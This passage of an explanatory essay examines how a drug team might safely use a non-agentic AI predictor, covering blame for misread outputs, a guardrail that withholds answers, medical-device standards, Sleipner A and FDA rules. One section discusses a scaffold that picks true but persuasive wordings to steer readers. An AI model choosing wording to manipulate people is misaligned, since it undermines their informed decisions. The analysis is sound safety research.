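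A failure also has to become visible before many more experiments begin. If a warning takes time d to appear and a new run starts every t, about d/t runs will start first. In the TGN1412 trial, the delay was about an hour and the interval was ten minutes, so six infusions started before the warning appeared, though one was a placebo. A laboratory that starts a run every half hour, day and night, would start 336 before noticing a problem that takes a week to appear. Faster robots increase that number unless the tests become faster too.

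Learning from accidents has a similar limit. In the series of 200 runs with a 1% risk each, the expected number of accidents is two. If the laboratory finds the cause after the first accident and fixes it completely, the expected number falls to 0.87. That is a large improvement if an accident means a broken furnace, but if it means a fatal exposure, the laboratory still has an 87% chance of causing one before it learns the cause.

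## Whether the fault lies with the operator or the design

Suppose the drug team reads its 5% as "safe" and drops the routine liver tests, and a patient suffers a serious liver injury. The argument for blaming the team runs as follows:

1. The predictor's answer was honest and calibrated.
2. The documentation stated the predictor's limits.
3. The team could have read and heeded them.
4. So the error is the team's.

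By the definition used so far, the team made an operator error. That conclusion is wrong only if it means that nobody else was at fault, which none of the three premises shows.

### What the premises leave out

For Bengio and colleagues, honesty concerns how the predictor arrives at its number. Their 2026 paper adds a requirement about meaning, called semantic coverage. The predictor must not confidently rule out the reading the operator intended, and any remaining ambiguity should show up as uncertainty in the answer. Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient is to die "if he gets the drug". In the earlier treatment table, that could mean the observational 6.7% or the interventional 10%. A predictor that gave both readings equal weight would return 8.3%, which is correct for neither, and the doctor could not tell from the number that the question was ambiguous. Semantic coverage deals with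 the predictor misunderstanding the operator, but the paper has no matching requirement that the operator understand the predictor.

The second premise relies on warnings, the type of risk control that safety engineers trust least. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) contains the official guidance on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It ranks three ways of controlling a risk by how well they generally work. The syringe examples below come from the guidance, and the last column applies the ranking to the drug team.

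| Rank | Single-use syringe | The team's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe design | The syringe destroys itself after use | The software shows a full sentence about compounds rated at 5%, never a bare number |
| 2. Protective measure | A clear sign shows when someone has used it | The software asks the team what the 5% refers to before continuing |
| 3. Information | A warning against reuse | A paragraph in the manual |

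Manufacturers must also verify that each measure works, including the warnings. A paragraph that nobody has tested on readers would not meet that standard.

The third premise depends on what "could" means. The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the mistakes of people at the scene, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create long before an accident. The engineer who ran Crater for the Columbia analysis could have refused to give a result, but his inexperience with the formula and his managers' early dismissal of the foam strike were latent conditions that made a refusal less likely. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that people attach the label "human error" afterwards, when they know which warning mattered, and that an investigation should start with that label instead of ending with it.

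The designer Donald Norman made a similar point about everyday objects. If many people push a door that they need to pull, the door is badly designed, even though any one of them could have pulled it. In the rain survey, most respondents in four European cities misunderstood "a 30% chance of rain". Each could have learned the right meaning, but anyone who publishes a bare percentage can expect many readers to get it wrong.

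### Foreseeable misuse

ISO 14971 makes this expectation a duty by requiring manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It includes slips and mistakes, deliberate misuse, and use for another medical purpose. Causes listed in the guidance include poor working culture, limited knowledge of the consequences and unclear procedures. Manufacturers can look for such misuse by watching people use the device in simulations, and later by studying actual use. According to Emergo by UL, a consultancy, they must then estimate the risk, apply controls and gather evidence from usability tests that the controls work.

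This duty can continue even when users understand a warning and ignore it. In one of the guidance's examples, tests show that users of a single-use device know the danger of reusing it, but some are likely to do so anyway. The Johner Institute, another consultancy, explains that intentional disregard of safety information counts as "abnormal use", a category that also includes sabotage and gross negligence. Better labelling can't solve that problem, but because the maker can foresee the reuse, it must still analyse the risk and may have to control it by some means other than the user interface.

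The standard specifies what makers must examine but does not assign blame after an accident. It also lets them accept a risk that they cannot practicably reduce further if the medical benefit, which excludes commercial advantages, outweighs it. The standard fits a general predictor poorly because a device maker starts by describing the intended use, including the patients, users and setting, and a system that accepts any true-or-false statement has no such description. A tool for choosing compounds is also probably not a medical device.

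The best argument for holding operators responsible is that the team knew what was at stake, had the authority to keep its liver tests, and had agreed to protect the patients, while LawZero could not have known that the team would drop the tests. If developers were held responsible for every bad decision based on a correct number, they would probably withhold useful answers and add so many warnings that people stopped reading them.

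On the other hand, a design fault affects every user. A developer can fix a misleading display once; if it doesn't, each new team has to learn to read the display correctly. The developer also sees mistakes from many teams, so it can recognise a pattern where each team would see only an isolated slip.

Each argument applies best to different errors. Developers can anticipate that people with all sorts of purposes will misread a bare 5%, or change a treatment input and mistake the resulting change in the prediction for the treatment's effect. Dropping the liver tests or dosing volunteers ten minutes apart depends on facts and choices specific to the team. When a bad display leads to a reckless plan, both the developers and the team are at fault, and correcting either the display or the plan might have prevented the injury.

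### Why the predictor cannot learn to be understood

The Scientist AI's designers forbid improving the predictor the way many software companies would improve a display, by measuring what users do with it and rewarding the versions that lead to better decisions. If teams made fewer mistakes with one trained version than with another, LawZero could not select the first for that reason.

The predictor can still forecast how people will misread an answer, but it cannot change the answer to compensate. If it predicts that the team will treat 5% as "safe", the honest answer is still 5%.

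The scaffold, which is allowed to consider consequences, therefore has to make answers usable. Bengio and colleagues list acceptable criteria for its choices, including fixed sets of tests and the predictor's own estimates of harm, but they don't list whether readers understand what they see. The system can explain an answer by returning the statements it used to reach it. Its training selects those statements because they help it predict accurately, so they may still be hard to follow.

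### The guardrail as a protection against misreading

The guardrail is the part of the scaffold that could catch a misreading before it does harm. For a harmful event H, it compares two predictions:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)).

Here q is the answer, c is the context, and the logit of a probability is its log-odds. Negative values of Δ count as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold someone has set. Bengio and colleagues call this arrangement "intentionally consequence-sensitive" and consider it compatible with the predictor's neutrality because the criterion is outside the predictor.

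The formula covers harm that results from releasing an answer, whatever the reason, so in principle it covers misreading. Let H be a serious liver injury in the team's trial of 100 people, which has about a 2% chance, as calculated earlier. Suppose routine liver tests would cut that chance to 0.2%, and the team would keep the tests if it got no answer but drop them if it misread the answer.

| What the team sees | Chance of misreading | Chance of H | Odds of H relative to withholding |
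|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | – | 0.20% | 1 |
| "5%" | 30% | 0.74% | 3.7 |
| A full sentence about compounds rated at 5% | 5% | 0.29% | 1.5 |

If α is the logarithm of 2, the guardrail withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of H. It would block the bare number and release the sentence.

To do this, the guardrail needs a good model of the reader. With these figures, it would release the 5% on its own if it estimated the chance of misreading at below about 11%, even though the real chance was 30%. Good data on misreading may be scarce, because people who misread a number seldom notice and record it. The guardrail is itself a use of the predictor, so an underestimate caused by missing data would be one of the honest mistakes that the safety argument excludes.

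The guardrail also needs information about how the team will see and use the answer. The same 5% is harmless to a student writing an essay. In the formula, the released answer is only the number q, so information about the display, the reader and the purpose has to come through the context c. Bengio and colleagues say that c typically contains the query's context and perhaps a history of earlier queries. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it has no other information about a particular team. The scaffold could prompt the team to state its purpose, but the team might change its plans after getting the answer.

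Someone has to choose H and α. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail would allow or block actions "based on our risk tolerances", but a drug company and its patients may have different tolerances. The guidance on ISO 14971 advises manufacturers to set their criteria before assessing the risks, so that the results can't influence the criteria. It seems sensible to set α in advance too.

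The scale on which the threshold is measured also matters. A rule against doubling the odds blocks an answer that raises the chance of H from one in a million to three in a million, but allows one that raises it from 20% to 30%. If H is equally bad in both cases, the second answer adds 50,000 times as much expected harm. (The formal definition clips extreme probabilities, so it might ignore the first increase.) This would be a strange rule for a hospital, though a designer worried about AI takeover might accept it.

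Limiting the total risk makes the threshold much stricter. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the answers a system releases. Suppose the budget allows the odds to double, and the system splits it equally among 100 answers. If the increases add up on the log-odds scale, each answer may raise the odds by only 0.7%. The full sentence in the table raises them by 45%, so it would exceed that limit.

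### What withholding costs

In the table, withholding the bare 5% figure prevents the most injuries, but it also keeps the figure from the 70% of teams that would have read it correctly. The guidance on ISO 14971 warns that removing a risk from a user interface can create another by restricting what users can do in a dangerous situation.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on simulated cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient may need treatment for several causes at once. An AI made a separate prediction for each of three conditions. In one arrangement, called selective prediction, the system withheld predictions likely to do harm, told the clinicians it had done so and left those decisions to them. This reduced the harm from relying too much on the AI. But the clinicians more often failed to treat a condition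 that needed treatment, and for these patients undertreatment may be worse than overtreatment. The paper concludes that selective prediction should not be "a default safety mechanism". The experiment also assumed that the system could identify potentially harmful predictions, so a real system might do worse.

The result also depends on what people do after the AI withholds an answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) notes that earlier studies of abstention in medical language models did not distinguish between the possible next steps. The drug team might run another test, consult a toxicologist or go ahead without the answer. Bengio and colleagues say that withholding an answer can trigger a safe fallback, but someone has to design that fallback for each use.

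Withholding answers can also mislead a team about the overall risk, even if every released answer is honest. A guardrail might withhold reassuring answers because they are the most likely to make a team drop its precautions. Suppose the predictor rates 80 of 100 compounds as low-risk and 20 as high-risk, and the guardrail withholds half of the low ratings. A third of the ratings the team sees are then high, instead of a fifth, so the team could conclude that the whole programme is more dangerous than the predictor estimates.

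### When clearer wording becomes influence

Rewording an answer avoids many of these drawbacks, but the software might then select true statements for their effect on the reader. The team's 5% can appear as "a 95% chance of being harmless", "a quarter of the usual risk for this chemistry" or "one in twenty such compounds injures patients". All three can be accurate. A scaffold that chose the wording with the lowest predicted chance of H would tend to choose the most alarming one, since a team that drops the compound injures nobody. If the company rewarded the scaffold for compounds approved, it would favour the most reassuring one.

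The designers wanted to keep this kind of pressure out of the predictor. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues criticised training on human approval because it selects for outputs that steer people. The selection is easier to inspect if it is moved into the scaffold, but an auditor who approves the rule "minimise H" may not foresee which sentences it will produce. A scaffold that searches for persuasive wording also begins to look like an agent, and the safety argument does not cover agents.

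How much the software can influence readers through its wording depends on how many choices it makes. A single choice between two templates for all users conveys at most one bit of information about what the designers want readers to do. A program that picks among 1,000 wordings for each of 100 answers can convey almost 1,000 bits, so it could steer readers far more.

A developer could reduce the danger by choosing wording based on whether people understand it, rather than on what they decide after reading it. The developer would test a few templates on people, ask them what the 5% is a probability of, and keep the template that most of them understand. This would rule out exaggerating the AI's confidence, even though some experiments found that exaggeration improved decisions. Some bad decisions would remain, because people can understand a number and still act badly on it.

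That seems a reasonable drawback for a system meant to inform people without steering them. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that human interests rightly shape human science, and they call this partiality "a condition of responsibility". They propose a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure that AI can handle such responsibility. Their design therefore leaves it with people, including the developers who choose the display and the threshold and the team that reads the answer.

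## Checks between a prediction and an action

Engineers and doctors often act on numbers they cannot easily confirm for themselves. Both professions have put checks between a model's output and a decision, but each check catches only some errors, and few have good evidence to support them.

### Safety factors

A structure's safety factor is the load at which it should fail divided by the largest load its designers expect. With a factor of 1.5, the structure survives if it is up to a third weaker than calculated or if the load is up to 50% larger than expected, but not both extremes at once.

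The drug team can do something similar with a probability. If the benefit is 10 units, the harm from an injury is 50, and no further test is available, it should go ahead when the risk is below 17%. If it first multiplies every predicted risk by three, it will go ahead only when the prediction is below 5.6%. The factor of three allows for errors in the prediction, while the 50 units measure only how bad an injury would be. A team that raised both because it distrusted the predictor would correct for the same doubt twice.

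A safety factor covers errors from any source, but only up to a certain size, and even the factor of 160 in the TGN1412 trial was too small.

### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base, 110 metres high, on the bed of the North Sea. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that the base's walls had to be thick enough to withstand water pressure but thin enough for the base to float, so the designers could not use a large safety factor. The designers specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500.

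On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a fjord so that they could float the deck over it. This step submerges such a structure about 20 metres deeper than it will ever be in service. About five metres short of the planned depth, a wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million.

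The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular gap between the base's large round cells. The designers' computer analysis had underestimated the shear stress there, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past another. The underestimate was 47%, according to an account based on a report by the research institute SINTEF. The method for calculating the wall's strength also gave too high a figure.

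| | Head of water on the tricell wall |
|---|---|
| Needed for fitting the deck | 70 m |
| Needed with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
| Failure predicted by the design code | 120 m |
| Actual failure | about 65 m |

The wall had a safety factor of 1.7 by the code's figure, but its real factor was 0.93. Collins and colleagues calculated that it would have withstood another 20 metres of water if certain steel bars had been half a metre longer. The base would then have survived with a factor of about 1.2, and perhaps nobody would have noticed either mistake. A run of successes is therefore weak evidence that safety factors are as large as designers think. Sleipner A was the builder's twelfth platform of this type, and eleven successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 24%.

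The software examined several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls because its figures for both stress and strength were wrong there. The engineers' check on the model therefore depended on the model's own output. A drug team's checks depend on its model in the same way if the team gives extra tests only to compounds with a high predicted risk.

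Checking some places at random can find faults that make places look safe. Suppose 100 of 5,000 places share such a fault. Checking the 50 places with the highest computed stress will find none of them, but checking 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one.

More review of the same kind would probably not have helped. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reports that the Sleipner design passed certified quality checks and external reviews. Wackers argues that there was "no error", because the designers did their job as well as possible under rules that left room for judgement, and the mistakes became visible only after the accident. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, one in the computer analysis and one in the layout of the steel.

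Collins and colleagues argue that engineers can nearly always get the most important figures from fairly simple hand calculations, and should always do so. The replacement base supports this view. Its designers used pre-computer methods because correcting the software would have taken too long, and the base was ready for sea in April 1993. But the designers already knew which walls to worry about, so this doesn't prove that hand calculations would have caught the problem the first time.

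A University of Toronto model based on a different theory of reinforced concrete predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run. The prediction was impressively close, although the researchers knew that the wall had failed and the design firm had hired two of them. According to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder also tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause. In this case, a different theory and a physical test identified a problem that formal reviews had missed, but one accident can't show how often independent checks work.

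### Stated limits and credibility ratings

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, in which engineers had used a formula far outside its tested range, NASA wrote a general standard for models, NASA-STD-7009. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), says the standard was originally a response to an action from a 2004 report and also took account of the accident board's findings.

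Under the standard, developers record a model's permissible uses, which depend on its purpose, its assumptions and the range over which they tested it. Users record their proposed use and compare it with the permissible ones. If it falls outside the limits, the results must carry a warning that states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and with what likely consequences. This check is for questions about cases unlike the data.

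The standard also requires ratings on eleven factors.

| Rated when the model is finished | Rated each time someone uses it |
|---|---|
| Origin and quality of the data used to build it | Fit between the proposed and permissible uses |
| Verification (does it work as designed?) | Origin and quality of the inputs |
| Validation (does it match the real world?) | Description of the uncertainty |
| Technical review of its development | Robustness of the results to changes in the inputs |
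| Management of its development | Technical review of the analysis |
| | Management of the analysis |

A NASA standard suggests rating a model on several factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. For a validation score of 2, the model's main outputs must match data from a sufficiently similar system, and for a 3, data from the real system. A predictor for the human liver that developers had compared only with rat studies would therefore score at most 2. The standard advises against combining the ratings, because a high score for management could hide a low one for validation.

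How strictly a team should apply the standard depends on how bad a wrong decision could be and how much the model influences that decision. If a patient could die, the team should apply the standard in full unless it has some data from humans. Even plentiful results from rats would leave the model with "significant" influence, because rats are only a similar system to humans.

The standard sets no minimum rating. A model can score 0 for validation and still comply if its users report the score. According to NASA's software handbook, an earlier version even accepted a clear statement that nothing had been done. The standard therefore ensures that managers know about a weakness, but they can still ignore it. No study seems to have compared decisions made with and without the standard.

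The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published ASME V&V 40 in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. Under this standard, developers define the question and the model's role in answering it, called its context of use. They then set goals for the evidence, which are stricter when the model has more influence or an error would do more harm. No one seems to have tested whether this leads to better decisions.

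### Testing in stages

Medicine makes more use of trials. Ideally, a prediction model goes through several stages before a hospital relies on it.

| Stage | Who acts on the predictions | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Nobody | Poor calibration for similar patients |
| Silent running on new patients | Nobody | Differences in local patients or records |
| Small supervised use | A few clinicians | Misreading and awkward displays |
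| Randomised trial | Clinicians, for randomly chosen cases or groups | Whether using the model helps patients |

The reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items for papers on prediction models, including where the data came from and which patients they cover, so a hospital can judge whether its own patients are similar. DECIDE-AI (2022) is a guideline for reporting on small-scale use with real patients, including how clinicians used the system and what went wrong. Both make problems easier to see, but a paper on a poor model can still comply with either.

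Researchers also have to follow such guidelines. Raji and Liu cite a survey of 41 randomised trials of AI in healthcare that found a systematic failure to meet reporting standards for trials. There seems to be no evidence on whether better reporting leads to better treatment.

Randomised trials provide the most direct evidence because they measure what happens to patients when clinicians use the model. Without a trial, the harmless-looking kidney alert might have been judged a success because clinicians responded to it. Raji and colleagues recommend measuring a model's effect on decisions separately from the decisions' effect on outcomes. If decisions don't change, a better display may help. If decisions change but patients do no better, the hospital needs a better treatment or a different way of choosing patients for it.

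Trials of rare harms have to be large. A trial needs about 4,600 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious injuries from 2% to 1%. It needs about twice as many if it randomises clinicians with 50 patients each and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between clinicians.

van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a cheaper method that reuses an ordinary trial of a treatment. The researcher looks only at patients whose random assignment happened to match the model's advice. Suppose a trial had these results.

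| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts high risk | 25 of 250 | 50 of 250 |
| Model predicts low risk | 15 of 250 | 10 of 250 |

If the advice is to treat only high-risk patients, the patients whose treatment matched it are the 250 high-risk ones who got the drug and the 250 low-risk ones who did not. Of these 500, 35 died, or 7%. Treating everyone would have given a death rate of 8%, and treating nobody 12%. The same kind of comparison would have shown that the lung-cancer policy described earlier was harmful, provided that the trial covered similar patients. But it shows what would happen if clinicians always followed the advice, and they may not.

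A randomised trial of a model can miss its effect on decisions. In a trial in Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu suggest that someone who sees a score only some of the time may ignore it to treat all cases consistently. In one of their models, a judge follows the score only if it is shown in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that showed the score in half the cases would find no effect, even though showing it in every case would change decisions. This possibility is theoretical, but it is a reason to randomise whole groups of decision-makers, rather than individual cases, where practical.

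### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another check is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people, along with other ways of making them think, such as delaying the AI's answer. Overall, people relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they just saw the AI's answer with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

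Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found a drawback to recording a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who did so were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing first may therefore reduce overreliance by making people more stubborn. This would not help the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, who already gave the AI too little weight.

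Some rules make it easier to follow a tool's recommendation than to depart from it. Raji and colleagues mention a state law under which judges must either follow a risk tool's recommendation or record a reason for not doing so.

Committing first also helps the drug team find evidence the predictor hasn't used. If the chemist writes down her concerns about a compound before she sees its rating, the team can check whether the rating already reflects the evidence behind them. If it doesn't, as with her unpublished experiment, the team can add the information and request a new rating. A form that recorded only her numerical estimate would lose most of this benefit, which depends more on her reasons.

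### US and EU rules on decision support

A 2016 American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use ordinary medical information instead of images or signals, and it must support a health professional's judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

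The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of this law in January 2026 and lists the guidance as final (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). The FDA issued a version on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January, according to Innolitics' transcript of the document, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, describe the data and test results in plain language, and point out missing or unexpected inputs.

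In its guidance, the FDA does not consider it realistic to review a prediction when a decision is urgent. Software that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours therefore remains a regulated device, while the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against a similar tool for longer-term risk. The FDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss something because no alert appeared.

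The rules have become looser overall. Exempt software can now give a single recommendation and, in some cases, a risk score (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). It also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

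The exemption treats a professional's ability to review a recommendation as a substitute for the regulator's own review. But a professional who can check a recommendation may not do so, and may not combine it well with what they already know. There is little evidence on either side. Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004.

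Cooley also lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment among the products that remain regulated. A plain risk score can therefore go unregulated while a model that predicts the effect of treatment is regulated, even though clinicians may use the risk score to guess at that effect.

The EU has no matching exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least the second-lowest risk class, and in higher classes if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of automation bias, but this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. No study seems to have tested whether the American or European rules reduce errors.

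### How far these checks carry over

Which checks are useful depends on how soon errors show, how many similar cases there are, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| | Large structures | Hospital prediction models | Drug team with a general predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors show | Often only under full load | Hours to months | Days for a cell test, perhaps years for a rare injury |
| Similar cases | Few | Often thousands | Many for familiar chemistry, few or none for new |
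| Can harm be undone? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes for a failed test, often not for an injured patient |
| Who is responsible? | Engineers and contractors | Licensed clinicians, hospitals and device makers | The company and the doctors running its trials; less clear for the predictor's developer |

When a team screens thousands of compounds with quick, cheap tests, it can use checks from medicine, such as testing the predictor locally and even randomising its use. When it first gives a compound to humans, its position is closer to that of the engineers, because it has one case and the harm may be permanent. It then needs safety margins and independent calculations, and should expose as few people as possible at first. The team may use the same predictor for both decisions, so it has to choose the checks for each one separately.

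A licence also gives someone a personal duty to refuse an unsafe plan. The doctors in the drug trial have a licence, but the chemist who questions the predictor may not. Liability gives companies another reason to check, though it can make learning from accidents harder. According to Wackers, the legal dispute over Sleipner A focused on the main contractor and lasted six years, during which important reports stayed confidential.

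Like the ISO standard for medical devices, most of these checks start from an intended use. A general predictor doesn't have one, and this is the biggest obstacle to applying the checks to it. Nobody could test it for every possible use either. If questions differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a million kinds of question, and testing each kind on 100 cases would take over 100 million cases.

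NASA's standard advises users of general-purpose software to assess both the package and the particular model they build with it. The Sleipner analysis used a popular general-purpose program, but the account based on SINTEF's report traces the error to an inaccurate approximation of the tricell, which a good record for the program elsewhere could not have corrected.

The drug team can treat the predictor as the package and its own type of question as the model. For example, it could define a use as "predicting serious liver injury for compounds from these 12 chemical families, in order to decide whether to run a rat study", and test the predictor on past compounds from those families. Evidence that the predictor works for this use would not automatically support using it to choose a dose for humans. The Scientist AI's guardrail might be able to enforce the stated limits, but someone still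 has to collect the evidence behind them.

### A checklist for the liver-injury example

The list below combines these checks for the team whose benefit is 10 units and whose cost is 50, and who can run a rat study for half a unit. Nobody has tested the list as a whole.

| When | Question to ask | The team's answer | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | What are our options, and at what risk would we switch? | Go ahead below 3.7%, run the rat study up to 45%, drop the compound above that | Taking a prediction for a recommendation |
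| Before asking | What do we know that the predictor doesn't? | The chemist has an odd, unpublished result | Relying too much on the predictor or counting evidence twice |
| Writing the question | Do we mean patients who happened to get the drug, or patients we would give it to? | Patients randomly assigned to the drug at the planned dose | Taking an association for an effect |
| Reading the answer | 5% of what? | Of compounds rated at 5%, one in twenty injures more than one patient in a thousand | Misreading the probability |
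| Reading the answer | How many similar compounds were in the tests? | Three, so the 5% is largely an extrapolation | Trusting an answer about an unfamiliar case |
| Before deciding | How wrong could the number be before we chose differently? | The rat study is best for any risk from 3.7% to 45% | Treating an estimate as exact |
| Before acting | Who has checked this without using the predictor? | An outside toxicologist, who also checks some low-risk compounds at random | Sharing the predictor's mistakes |
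| Before acting | Has anyone reviewed the whole plan, and would harm show before the next dose? | Yes; one patient goes first, and the others wait for the liver results | Chaining predictions into an unexamined experiment |
| Afterwards | What did we predict, do and observe? | A log, plus tests on a few of the compounds we dropped | Self-fulfilling predictions |

The second question could make the most difference here. Without the chemist's result, the risk is 5%. If the rats' liver enzymes then stay normal, it falls to about 1.2%, well below the 17% limit for going ahead, so the team can proceed. But her result might raise the risk to 40%, the rate found earlier for compounds that worried her despite a 5% rating. The rat study would still be the best next step, but normal enzymes would lower the risk only to 13%. That is just below the limit, so the team would have good reason to repeat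 her experiment before giving the drug to anyone.
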